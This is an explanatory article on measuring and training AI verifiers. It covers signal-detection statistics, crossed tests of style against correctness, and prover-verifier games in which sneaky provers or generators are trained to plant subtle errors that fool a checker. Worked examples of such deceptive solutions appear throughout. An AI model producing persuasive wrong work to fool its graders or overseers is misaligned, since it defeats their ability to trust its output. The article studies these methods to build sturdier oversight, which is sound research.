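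where $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Picture the verifier's suspicion of right answers and of wrong answers as two bell curves of the same width. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between their centres, measured in widths. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A positive $c$ means that the verifier is slow to reject, and a negative $c$ means that it is quick to.

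Suppose that after training on persuasive errors, a verifier rejects 80 per cent of wrong answers, up from 60 per cent, but also rejects 24 per cent of right answers, up from 10 per cent. Its $d'$ has barely changed, from 1.53 to 1.55, while $c$ has fallen from 0.51 to −0.07. Lowering the old verifier's threshold for rejecting answers would have given nearly the same result.

Figures in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) show both kinds of change. The researchers planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about images and asked models to find them. The hardest errors to find were omissions, where the explanation skips a critical premise or step. With a generic prompt, a model caught 31 per cent of omissions and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of sound explanations. A prompt that listed the types of error raised the catch rate to 79 per cent and left the false alarm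 rate at 20 per cent, so $d'$ rose from about 0.35 to 1.65. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions would look best on catch rate alone, at 90 per cent, but it flagged half of the sound explanations, and $d'$ fell to 1.28.

Accuracy can hide the same difference. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to use a tool. Two models had almost equal balanced accuracy on one benchmark, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool and the other used it on most examples. By adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations, the researchers could change its criterion, or readiness to act, almost independently of its sensitivity. On the same benchmark, this raised one model's tool use from 37 to 55 per cent of examples and lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Training a model on correct labels raised its sensitivity but also shifted its criterion.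 Training a verifier on labelled errors could easily have both effects, so developers need to measure both.

If the two curves have different spreads, $d'$ depends on where the threshold is. For example, suspicion of wrong answers might have twice the spread of suspicion of right ones, because some errors are clumsy and others persuasive. If the centres are two of the narrower spreads apart, lowering the threshold until $F$ rises from 10 to 24 per cent reduces $d'$ from 1.64 to 1.35, even though the scores haven't changed. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends either a measure that allows for unequal spreads or the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require bell curves. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious to the verifier than a randomly chosen right one. In this example it is 0.81 at both thresholds. Calculating the AUC requires scores,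 so it can't be used for a verifier that only answers yes or no.

A verifier might also be biased toward one answer word. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "no" meant going ahead, and found that in four of 16 models the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward "no". We can check a verifier the same way by asking it both "Is this solution right?" and "Does this solution contain a mistake?" A verifier biased toward "no" will look strict on the first question and lenient on the second.

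### The crossed test

Even a real rise in $d'$ does not prove that a verifier finds flaws, because $d'$ also rises when a shortcut happens to work on the test set. A crossed test helps tell these cases apart by varying correctness and style separately. It measures how often the verifier rejects persuasive wrong answers, plain wrong answers, persuasive right answers and plain right answers.

The persuasive right answers matter most and are the easiest to forget. If a test compares persuasive errors with assorted right answers, persuasiveness still tends to go with being wrong, as it does in the training data. If one model wrote all the persuasive errors in both training and testing, a verifier that recognises that model's writing will seem to find flaws. To rule this out, the same model should also write the persuasive right answers, and another model or a person should write a fresh set of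 persuasive errors. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a related problem in one version of their game, where the helpful and sneaky provers seemed to develop distinct styles that revealed which of them had written a solution.

The table gives invented rejection rates for a verifier before training and for four verifiers that have each learned one lesson. All four reject 70 per cent of the familiar writer's persuasive errors, up from 30 per cent before training. Every increase in a rejection rate corresponds to the same shift on the bell curve.

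| What the verifier learned | Persuasive errors, familiar writer | Persuasive errors, new writer | Plain errors | Persuasive right answers, familiar writer | Plain right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Find the flaw | 70% | 70% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Distrust the style | 70% | 70% | 90% | 41% | 10% |
| Recognise the source | 70% | 30% | 90% | 41% | 10% |
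| Reject more of everything | 70% | 70% | 99% | 41% | 41% |

Each lesson produces a different pattern of results. A verifier that fully reversed the style cue would differ slightly from the row for distrust, because it would also reject fewer plain errors than before.

Real verifiers will probably learn a mixture, and the crossed test can roughly estimate the proportions. Suppose the rejection rate rises from 30 to 70 per cent for persuasive errors, from 10 to 22 per cent for persuasive right answers, and from 10 to 14 per cent for plain right answers. On the $z$ scale, these rises are 1.05, 0.51 and 0.20. General suspicion accounts for 0.20, the rise for plain right answers. Distrust of the style or its writer accounts for another 0.31. The remaining 0.54, about half of the improvement, is specific to wrong answers. This calculation assumes that the effects add up on the $z$ scale, and it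 requires enough answers of each kind. With 100 answers, a rate of 10 per cent has a margin of error of about six points.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on pairs of answers that vary in both correctness and style. For each question, a language model rewrote a right and a wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Each right version is paired with each wrong one. In "Easy" pairs the right answer has the richer style, in "Normal" pairs the styles match, and in "Hard" pairs the wrong answer has the richer style. In most cases the same model wrote both answers, so recognising the writer is little help.

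In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment on quantum superposition, a reward model gave the right answer a score of 4.48. It gave 4.47 to a version made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

The table shows how often several reward models preferred the right answer.

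| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The 2024 Skywork model relied on style so heavily that it did worse than chance on Hard pairs. For mathematics, its Hard accuracy was only 28.4 per cent. This may slightly overstate the problem, because the short solutions are summaries and a verifier has some reason to prefer a solution that shows all its working. SOLAR had the best Hard accuracy among the 20 highest-ranked models, partly because it used the reverse cue and favoured plain answers, but it did worse than the 2024 Skywork model when the styles matched. The accuracy of the newer model, from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), barely depends on style. Strong dependence on length and formatting is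 therefore not inevitable, though a verifier could still use other surface cues.

For training on persuasive errors, the change in Normal accuracy is the most informative. A verifier that has only learned to distrust rich style should gain on Hard pairs, lose on Easy pairs and stay the same on Normal ones. Wang and colleagues produced almost exactly this pattern by giving some training pairs more weight than others, with the weights chosen to make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones. Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, and Normal accuracy fell by 1.5. A large gain on Hard pairs can therefore occur without any improvement in telling right from wrong when the styles match.

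Other changes can raise Hard accuracy without lowering Easy accuracy. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gave less weight to training pairs if rewriting the surface of the preferred answer changed the model's judgement. For the smaller model, Hard accuracy rose from 41.3 to 50.0 per cent and Normal accuracy from 74.4 to 78.2, while Easy accuracy stayed at about 91.

A test made of pairs can't detect general suspicion, for the same reason that the comparison loss can't teach it. Measuring general suspicion requires a threshold and separate rejection rates for right and wrong answers.

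### What a surface-only classifier can find

Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before they train a verifier. They can train a small classifier on features such as length, the number of headings or the opening words, without showing it the mathematics. If it predicts the labels of unseen answers better than chance, the data contains a shortcut that the verifier could learn.

Overall accuracy can hide a link between style and correctness. In the set that contained only persuasive errors, the best style rule is right only 55 per cent of the time, even though every plain answer is right. It is safer to check the share of right answers for each feature separately. A result at chance also covers only the listed features, and the list may omit a habit that identifies the writer.

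Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for features. They had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, such as a test for whether a text exceeds a certain length, and kept those linked to the labels in two separate samples. In RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, they found patterns including length, formatting and, among the mathematics answers, an opening in the style of a teacher.

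A model may not learn a shortcut even when its training data contains one. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested two older language models that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They edited each pattern out of the text while preserving the correct label, and measured whether the model's prediction changed. Of ten patterns that predicted the labels, one model relied on nine and the other on six. Neither model used one of the strongest patterns, which raised the odds of a particular label tenfold. Developers can therefore use the surface classifier to find possible shortcuts in a dataset, but they have to test the trained verifier to find out whether it learned them.

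Researchers can build test items on which such a classifier must fail. Dong and colleagues paired each tool with a situation that it improves and one that it makes worse, such as a humidifier in a dry room and in a wet one. A classifier trained on the wording of their questions did no better than chance on new situations with unfamiliar tools. The coat problem can be made into a similar pair. "The two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the coat costs $80" is right if the shop adds $20 and then takes $20 off, but wrong if it adds 25 per cent and then takes 25 per cent off. The text of the solution is identical in both cases, so a classifier can't use its style or source to tell whether it is right.

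### Asking the verifier to name the flaw

If a verifier writes an analysis, we can ask it what is wrong with a solution it rejects. This is a stricter test than checking its verdict, provided that someone knows where the flaw is. Suppose a verifier rejects 70 per cent of a set of persuasive but wrong ten-step solutions, each with one flawed step. If it relies on style and picks a step at random, it will reject the solution and name the flawed step only 7 per cent of the time. If it finds the flaws, it should do both close to 70 per cent of the time.

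Asking for the general type of error is a weaker test because there are few types to choose from. Results can also vary greatly by type. Park and colleagues gave a model 50 explanations containing each type of error and asked it about each explanation five times. The model correctly identified contradictions in every attempt and identified invented details in 95.6 per cent of attempts, but it identified omissions in only 28.4 per cent. Omissions are harder to identify because the model has to notice something that isn't in the text. A good average could therefore hide a failure to identify omissions, the flaw that persuasive solutions are most likely to contain.

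A verifier can use a shortcut to find even the exact location of an error if planting the error changed the style at that step. Asking the verifier to explain or correct the mistake makes this shortcut harder to exploit, as does including natural errors that people have located by hand. However, judging a verifier by its explanations could underrate it, since it might detect a flaw reliably and still describe it badly.

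Many verifiers output only a score, without identifying the error. Developers can test these verifiers by editing the solution and checking how the score changes. In the persuasive coat solution, they could replace the claim that the changes cancel with the correct calculation, change the final price to $75, and keep the same confident tone. If the verifier had found the flaw, its score should rise sharply. Its score should stay low if developers instead rewrote the flawed solution in halting, untidy prose without changing the reasoning.

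## What happens when a generator is trained to fool the verifier?

Once a verifier rejects every error in a fixed set of persuasive errors, it can learn little more from that set, though it may still accept other kinds of mistakes. Several teams have therefore trained a generator to produce wrong solutions that the current verifier accepts, trained the verifier on those solutions, and repeated the cycle. Each round gives the verifier new examples of errors it misses. But most of the wrong examples then come from one generator, and the verifier could learn to recognise that generator's style instead of checking the work.

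### The original game

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set up the game between two neural networks. A prover looks at a yes-or-no problem and sends a message to a weaker verifier, which answers the problem. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, but it rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", even if that answer is wrong. So the prover gains by sending good evidence when the correct answer is yes and misleading evidence when it is no.

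Two properties from the theory of interactive proofs define success:

- Completeness: whenever the true answer is yes, some prover can get the verifier to answer yes.
- Soundness: whenever the true answer is no, no prover can.

A verifier can wrongly reject correct answers, which is a failure of completeness, or wrongly accept incorrect ones, which is a failure of soundness. Soundness is much harder to test because it must hold against every possible prover, not just the one in training.

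The outcome depends on the order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies. If the prover chooses first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any information to answer correctly. If both choose at once, a complete and sound verifier is stable, but so is a useless one that ignores every message. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier chooses first, before it sees the problem, and then faces the best possible prover, the only stable outcomes are complete and sound. Their proof relies on an idealised setting. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) constructed a problem for which the guarantee fails once the restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed.

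In one experiment, the networks worked on small images of red and blue squares, and each image contained one plus sign. The verifier had to report the colour of the plus but could inspect only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of a plus in the colour it was arguing for. If there was none, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

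The verifier could have reached high accuracy during training without checking anything. Anil and colleagues warned that it might instead detect the prover's "tell", some feature of the messages that happens to go with the answer. To find out, they froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by adjusting the messages directly with a powerful optimiser. If the verifier relied on a tell, either attack would remove it. The verifier's precision, which is the share of its yes answers that are right, stayed at 1.00 against the stronger prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. The precision of a second verifier, trained alongside a prover that always helped, fell to zero under both attacks.

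### Helpful and sneaky provers

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to grade-school word problems, using language models from the GPT-4 family. Those models are several generations old, so the pattern of results matters more than the exact numbers.

One model plays both provers, under different instructions. As the helpful prover it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and as the sneaky prover for wrong ones. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw as a "study aid" and forbid the model to point it out. Each round of the game has three stages:

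1. A new verifier, starting from the same initial model each time, trains on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. A new prover, also starting from scratch, trains by reinforcement learning against this verifier, with its role chosen at random.
3. The prover's solutions join the mixture for the next round's verifier.

Nothing else carries over between rounds. Each round uses the same amount of verifier training and the same number of solutions per problem, half of them right and half wrong. Any difference between one round's verifier and the next therefore comes from the kind of solutions in the mixture. The constant balance also removes one reason for a verifier to become more likely to reject solutions regardless of whether they are right.

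Kirchner and colleagues compared two main rewards for the prover. Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution, and let $V'$ be that score minus the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution fits the role if it is right and the prover is helpful, or wrong and the prover is sneaky. The signed relative convincingness reward (SRC) is

$$r_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not fit} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

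and the correctness-gated convincingness reward (CGC) is

$$r_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution fits the role} \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The difference looks technical, but it changes what a sneaky prover learns first. The table uses invented scores and an average of zero.

| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
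| Wrong and convincing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right and convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Wrong and clumsy | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Under SRC, a clumsy wrong solution earns less than a convincing right one, so the prover has to stay convincing while it learns to produce wrong solutions. Under CGC, the clumsy wrong solution earns more, so the prover does best to start producing wrong solutions immediately, in whatever way is easiest, and try to raise its score afterwards. In the experiments, the sneaky prover's accuracy collapsed quickly under CGC, while its scores rose more slowly than under SRC.

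### Did the verifiers become harder to fool?

With SRC, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds before its wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. One model played both roles, so its training as the helpful prover might have made it worse at the sneaky role. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate sneaky-only provers against the frozen verifier from each of five rounds, using SRC, CGC, or the verifier's score alone as the reward. These provers generally took longer to fool later verifiers.

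Larger verifiers were harder to fool. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the first round. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. But the method failed at both extremes of verifier size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to weak provers. One as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds, perhaps because a prover of equal ability can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that they had chosen poor settings for those sizes.

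The attack results need careful interpretation because, for two of the three rewards, the attacker had to match the average score of the helpful prover's right solutions from the same round. Training raises that average, so an attack could take longer because the threshold had risen. The attack on the score alone avoids this problem because it had a fixed threshold, counting as successful when fewer than 20 per cent of the attacker's answers were right.

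The team also tested best-of-n selection, drawing equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each round's helpful prover. Without equal numbers, a verifier could appear to improve just because the prover was right more often. The verifier's top choice was right more often in later rounds. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round's prover, and later solutions may have been easier to judge. Having every verifier score one fixed pool of solutions would have shown whether the verifiers themselves improved.

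The sneaky solutions did become subtler. In one from round 3, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and wrongly gets 3.25, but everything after that follows correctly, and it rounds up to four gallons. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough. Another high-scoring solution from the same round makes a more obvious error, using 11 as the number of days in November.

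The evidence on human readers comes from two studies, one much weaker than the other. In the main study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution and made almost 16,000 judgements. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately when the solutions came from later rounds. People were worse at judging later sneaky solutions in an earlier pilot, but it had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because learning or fatigue could have affected it. Practice would tend to improve accuracy, but fatigue would reduce it, so the fall may have been due to fatigue rather than subtler flaws.

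### When the writer gives away the answer

In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues examine a weakness of the game, which is that the verifier can score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. This works because the helpful prover mostly writes right solutions and the sneaky prover mostly writes wrong ones. If 80 per cent of the helpful prover's solutions and 5 per cent of the sneaky prover's were right, a verifier that saw equal numbers from each and accepted only the helpful prover's would be correct 87.5 per cent of the time. Balancing right and wrong solutions overall doesn't help, because most of the right ones still come from one prover and most of the wrong ones from the other.

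To test how easily a model could tell the two provers apart, the team trained a very small classifier, or discriminator, to predict which one had written a solution. They trained a new discriminator for every 400 steps of prover training and measured its AUC, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. With SRC, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 in the last round. With CGC, the provers remained easy to separate throughout.

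This matches the results of the two games. Under SRC, the sneaky prover took longer to succeed in later rounds. Under CGC, the time it needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that once the two provers have distinct styles, the verifier mainly learns to recognise those styles and does not become more robust. The rewards plausibly explain the distinct styles, since CGC lets the sneaky prover settle into any easy way of being wrong, while SRC keeps both roles close to what the verifier already rates as convincing. However, this is a comparison of two training schemes, and the team had tuned the data mixture for SRC and reused it for CGC.

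The discriminator shows what information is in the data, but the verifier may not have used that information. The direct test would be to check the verifier's scores on the helpful prover's wrong solutions and the sneaky prover's right ones. A verifier that scores solutions by which prover wrote them should overrate the first group and underrate the second. Such solutions existed, especially early in each round, but Kirchner and colleagues do not report the verifier's scores for the two groups.

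The AUC near 1 is also hard to interpret. Early sneaky solutions often contained several blatant mistakes. One problem asks how many glasses of lemonade remain after Alex sells 60 per cent of 120, and the sneaky solution speculates about whether relatives pressured Alex to sell. A discriminator could spot such a solution because it is nonsense, which is a good reason to reject it. Training the discriminator only on wrong solutions from both provers would have shown how much of the separation came from writing habits.

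The discriminator's AUC was near 0.5, so it evidently could neither check the mathematics nor recognise the writer. If it had been able to check the mathematics, it could have used correctness to tell the provers apart. Any remaining cue must have been too subtle for a very small model trained on a small dataset, though a larger verifier might have found one.

The near-chance AUC describes the last round's solutions, which the last verifier never trained on because the verifier trains before the prover in each round. That verifier trained on a mixture of solutions from the original prover and the earlier rounds, including the first, when the provers were easiest to separate. The AUC therefore shows that the game can produce solutions without an obvious tell, but not that any of the tested verifiers had trained mainly on such solutions.

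The tell may also have faded because both provers were trained on the same verifier's scores. If the verifier favoured a certain style, both would move towards it, and the discriminator would lose its cue even though the verifier was still judging style. But a verifier that judged only style should have been easy to fool, because the sneaky prover could copy the style and change the answer. Fooling the verifier instead became harder, which makes this explanation less likely.

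Other results also suggest that the verifiers learned more than how to tell which prover wrote a solution. In the best-of-n test, the helpful prover wrote every solution, so recognising the writer could not help a verifier pick a correct one. The sneaky-only attackers were newly trained, so they did not necessarily have an earlier prover's habits.

The most useful comparison is a variant of the game with no roles. A single prover was rewarded with the verifier's score whether its answer was right or wrong, and the verifier then trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from that prover, so it couldn't judge correctness by who wrote a solution. The prover generally took longer to exploit later verifiers, and the verifiers also improved at best-of-n selection. However, when the team attacked them with the SRC and CGC rewards, their robustness increased only some of the time. Verifiers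 can apparently learn from adversarial errors even when the writer's identity doesn't give away the wrong answers, though the gains were less consistent in this variant.

### Making both writers explain an answer

Training the helpful prover to be clear made it less accurate than a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and about 80 per cent for the other model. To avoid this loss, they split the prover's job between a solver and a translator. The solver first learns to get right answers and then stays fixed. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue for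 a different one.

The experiment used older, small models, with Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The table shows how often each system was right on 1,024 test problems.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the first three rows are solid evidence that explaining an answer separately need not reduce accuracy. The last row is a weaker comparison because Kim and Lee's models, verifier loss and reinforcement learning method differed from those of Kirchner and colleagues, and they stopped the ordinary game at round 4. They also point out that their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its accuracy.

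Splitting the job also weakens the link between who wrote a solution and whether it is correct, although the paper does not discuss this. If the solver is right 57 per cent of the time, so is the faithful translator. Suppose half the translations are faithful and half are sneaky ones that are always wrong. A verifier that rejected everything would be correct 71.5 per cent of the time. One that recognised the writer, accepting every faithful translation and rejecting every sneaky one, would be correct 78.5 per cent of the time, a gain of 7 points. The gain is 30 points with the invented figures used earlier for the ordinary game.

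Kim and Lee's evidence for a better verifier is that the sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first. They did not measure how easy the two translators were to tell apart, and they ran no study with people. In one of the examples they print from round 8, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Both translations calculate 42 and 126. The faithful one then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition, while the sneaky one gives 126.

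The pair is well matched, since almost the same working leads to a right answer and a wrong one. But the faithful proof omits its last step, so the verifier has to do the addition itself. The wording also differs slightly. The faithful translation opens with "Of course!" and the sneaky one with "Great!", and only the sneaky answer includes the word "books". One pair isn't enough to show a pattern, but if these differences recurred across the data, a discriminator could use them to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

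### Corrupting one step at a time

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applied the game to single steps, producing a verifier called APRM. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution in MATH, a set of competition problems. The verifier, a process reward model (PRM), then judges the new step.

| Rewritten step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
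|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Right | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the PRM both start from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and take turns training for five updates each. Half of the PRM's training examples are original steps, and half are wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the generator.

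The generator's errors became harder to spot as training went on. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The question asks for the chance that the second roll is a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged the two to get 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is 2/9.

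Juneja and colleagues prove that a version of their game converges to an equilibrium. The proof concerns the players' strategies, not the weights of a neural network, and they do not claim to have found the equilibrium. The stabilising measures the theory recommends seemed to help. With one solver, accuracy on three tests fell from 85.2 to 78.4 per cent when the team removed the special optimiser and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output.

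Most of the evidence comes from using the PRM to guide other models. A solver proposes up to five versions of each step, and the PRM judges them. Juneja and colleagues report that, across four solvers and five tests, accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher with APRM than with ReST-MCTS, a PRM trained on labels from an automated search. Weighting their individual results equally gives a smaller lead of 2.3 points.

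| Test | APRM's average lead over ReST-MCTS |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.9 points |
| JEEBench | 3.1 points |
| OlympiadBench | 5.2 points |
| AIME25 | 2.6 points |
| AMC | 1.6 points |
| All five | 2.3 points |

The paper reports APRM's lead on JEEBench as 5.3 points and calls it the largest, but the largest is on OlympiadBench. Giving the tests different weights would not explain every discrepancy, because the printed averages for the solver Gemma-3-27B differ by 12.6 points, while APRM leads by no more than 6.4 on any single test.

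The error affects one of the paper's main arguments. Juneja and colleagues say that PRMs trained on fixed data fall behind as solvers get stronger. As evidence, they cite a ReST-MCTS result on Gemma-3-27B that is 7.6 points below Tree of Thoughts, a prompting method. In a plain average of the five tests, ReST-MCTS is 2.2 points ahead. APRM's lead over ReST-MCTS appears real but modest, and the individual results do not show the decline that Juneja and colleagues describe.

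### Did APRM learn general properties of errors?

The correct steps in APRM's training data come from the dataset's worked solutions, and a language model wrote all the wrong ones. A PRM could therefore reduce its training loss by recognising the generator's writing. Juneja and colleagues conclude that APRM learns transferable properties of incorrect reasoning, but the paper does not rule out this other explanation because it includes no test that varies style while keeping correctness fixed.

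The program that labels the steps limits this shortcut by accepting only rewritten steps that are between half and twice the length of the original, moderately similar in meaning, and different in no more than about a third of their characters. The generator therefore has to keep most of the original wording. But changing a third of a step is still more than enough to show a recognisable habit, and the training mixture contains no correct steps written by the generator that would train a PRM not to rely on that habit.

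The labels have their own bias. Besides similarity and the matching of names and numbers, the program uses algebraic and numerical checks, which is better than relying on similarity alone. But these checks compare the new step with the original. If the generator replaced the original with a valid step that used a different method, both checks could count the difference as an error. The PRM would then learn to give low scores to unfamiliar methods.

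Some of the results are hard to explain by the verifier recognizing who wrote a step. When the PRM guides GPT-OSS or Gemma, the solver writes both the right and the wrong steps, so familiarity with the generator's writing does little to tell them apart. The same is true of PRM800K, where one model wrote nearly all the steps and people labelled them. In a chart of results on part of that dataset, APRM has the highest accuracy, precision and recall. Changing the threshold would normally raise precision and lower recall, or the reverse, so the result suggests that APRM is better at distinguishing right steps from wrong ones.

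APRM also did well as a reward for training a solver, where the solver can exploit any weakness in the reward. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8 per cent on MATH500 with APRM's score in the reward, compared with 83.0 for ReST-MCTS and 80.0 for a reward based only on the final answer. But the reward with APRM's score also included the correctness of the final answer, which would have discouraged the solver from just writing whatever APRM scored highly.

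The evidence of transfer to other subjects is weaker. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the solver. With the smallest solver, Tree of Thoughts beat both without using a trained PRM, scoring 47.6 per cent to APRM's 43.2.

The failures are more revealing. APRM repeatedly accepted steps that used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, the solver applied Jensen's inequality to a function that is concave only up to √3, although the variables could be larger. In another, it applied the alternating series test to

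$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n}$$

and concluded that the series converges. The test requires the signs to alternate from term to term, but here they come in ever longer runs. Juneja and colleagues point out this mistake, then say that the series converges conditionally. It actually diverges, because each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2, so the partial sums never settle. A false claim about a theorem's conditions is evidently easy for people to miss as well.

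Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator rarely produces errors of this kind, perhaps because the model is too small. If so, APRM learned to detect the kinds of mistakes the generator made rather than errors in general. A generator trained to fool the verifier exposes it only to mistakes the generator can produce, so the verifier may still miss others.

### A critic tested on other models' mistakes

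*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic that writes a short analysis of a step before giving its verdict. Its opponent, a sneaky generator, chooses one of five types of error and rewrites a correct step to include it. Both models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and learned their roles from PRM800K before playing each other.

The labels come from Monte Carlo estimation, in which a solver repeatedly finishes the solution from both the original step and the altered one. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if the solver reached the right answer at least 75 per cent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This rule should remove most harmless changes, but it also removes real errors from which the solver sometimes recovers.

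In the game, ordinary solvers wrote the right steps and the sneaky generator wrote the wrong ones, so the critic could have learned to recognise the generator's writing. Using three solvers from two model families made the right steps more varied, but the wrong steps still all came from the generator. The critic was evaluated, however, on ProcessBench, which contains steps written by 12 models and not by the generator, with the errors located by people. On equal numbers of right and wrong steps, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent before the game to 76.8 after one round and 77.7 after two, a gain that recognising the generator can't explain.

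Two of the tests give separate figures for right and wrong steps, which makes it possible to calculate the critic's sensitivity, $d'$.

| Test | Stage | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the game | 67.8% | 74.2% | 1.11 |
| PRM800K | Round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 1.32 |
| PRM800K | Round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 1.40 |
| DeltaBench | Before the game | 45.9% | 64.0% | 0.26 |
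| DeltaBench | Round 1 | 68.4% | 49.3% | 0.46 |
| DeltaBench | Round 2 | 68.2% | 52.8% | 0.54 |

The critic became better at telling right steps from wrong ones on both tests. Its threshold also shifted after round 1, becoming much stricter on PRM800K and much more lenient on DeltaBench, whose long solutions come from reasoning models. Counting only the errors caught would have made the training look like a large success on PRM800K and a failure on DeltaBench.

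The gains depended on the generator and critic being fairly evenly matched. After the first round, the new generator fooled the new critic only 13.2 per cent of the time. When Chen and colleagues added data from that pairing, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench fell from 76.8 to 72.0 per cent. They got a better result by pairing the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5 per cent of the time. This makes sense, since a critic learns little from errors it already rejects.

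It is less clear that the errors had to come from an opponent. Chen and colleagues compared different ways of running the game but did not train a critic on ordinary errors with the same reinforcement learning, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The reward also depended only on the verdict, so the critic could earn it by citing an invented flaw. Shao and colleagues tried to close this loophole.

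The practical benefits were smaller than the gains on the benchmarks. The critic checked each step as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote it, and a majority vote over five solutions gave the final answer. On MATH500, accuracy was 85.2 per cent, compared with 84.6 for the best competing PRM. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 23.3 and 16.7 per cent, a difference of two problems out of 30.

The verifier's threshold can drift for reasons that have little to do with the errors. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o-mini to judge whether programs met their specifications. They took working programs written by people and had a model plant a bug in half of them. The median edit distance was only seven, which left little room for a recognisable style. They trained the verifier for eight rounds, each time keeping only the examples it had judged correctly.

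That filter can make a cautious verifier more cautious. Suppose the verifier accepts 60 per cent of working programs and rejects 90 per cent of faulty ones. From 100 of each, the filter keeps 60 correct acceptances and 90 correct rejections, so three-fifths of the next round's training examples are rejections. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this drift in a verifier that judged two debating provers and in one that trained without a prover. They greatly reduced it by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels, which also made the verifier that trained alone much more accurate.

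## Do today's verifiers check reasoning or recognise how reasoning sounds?

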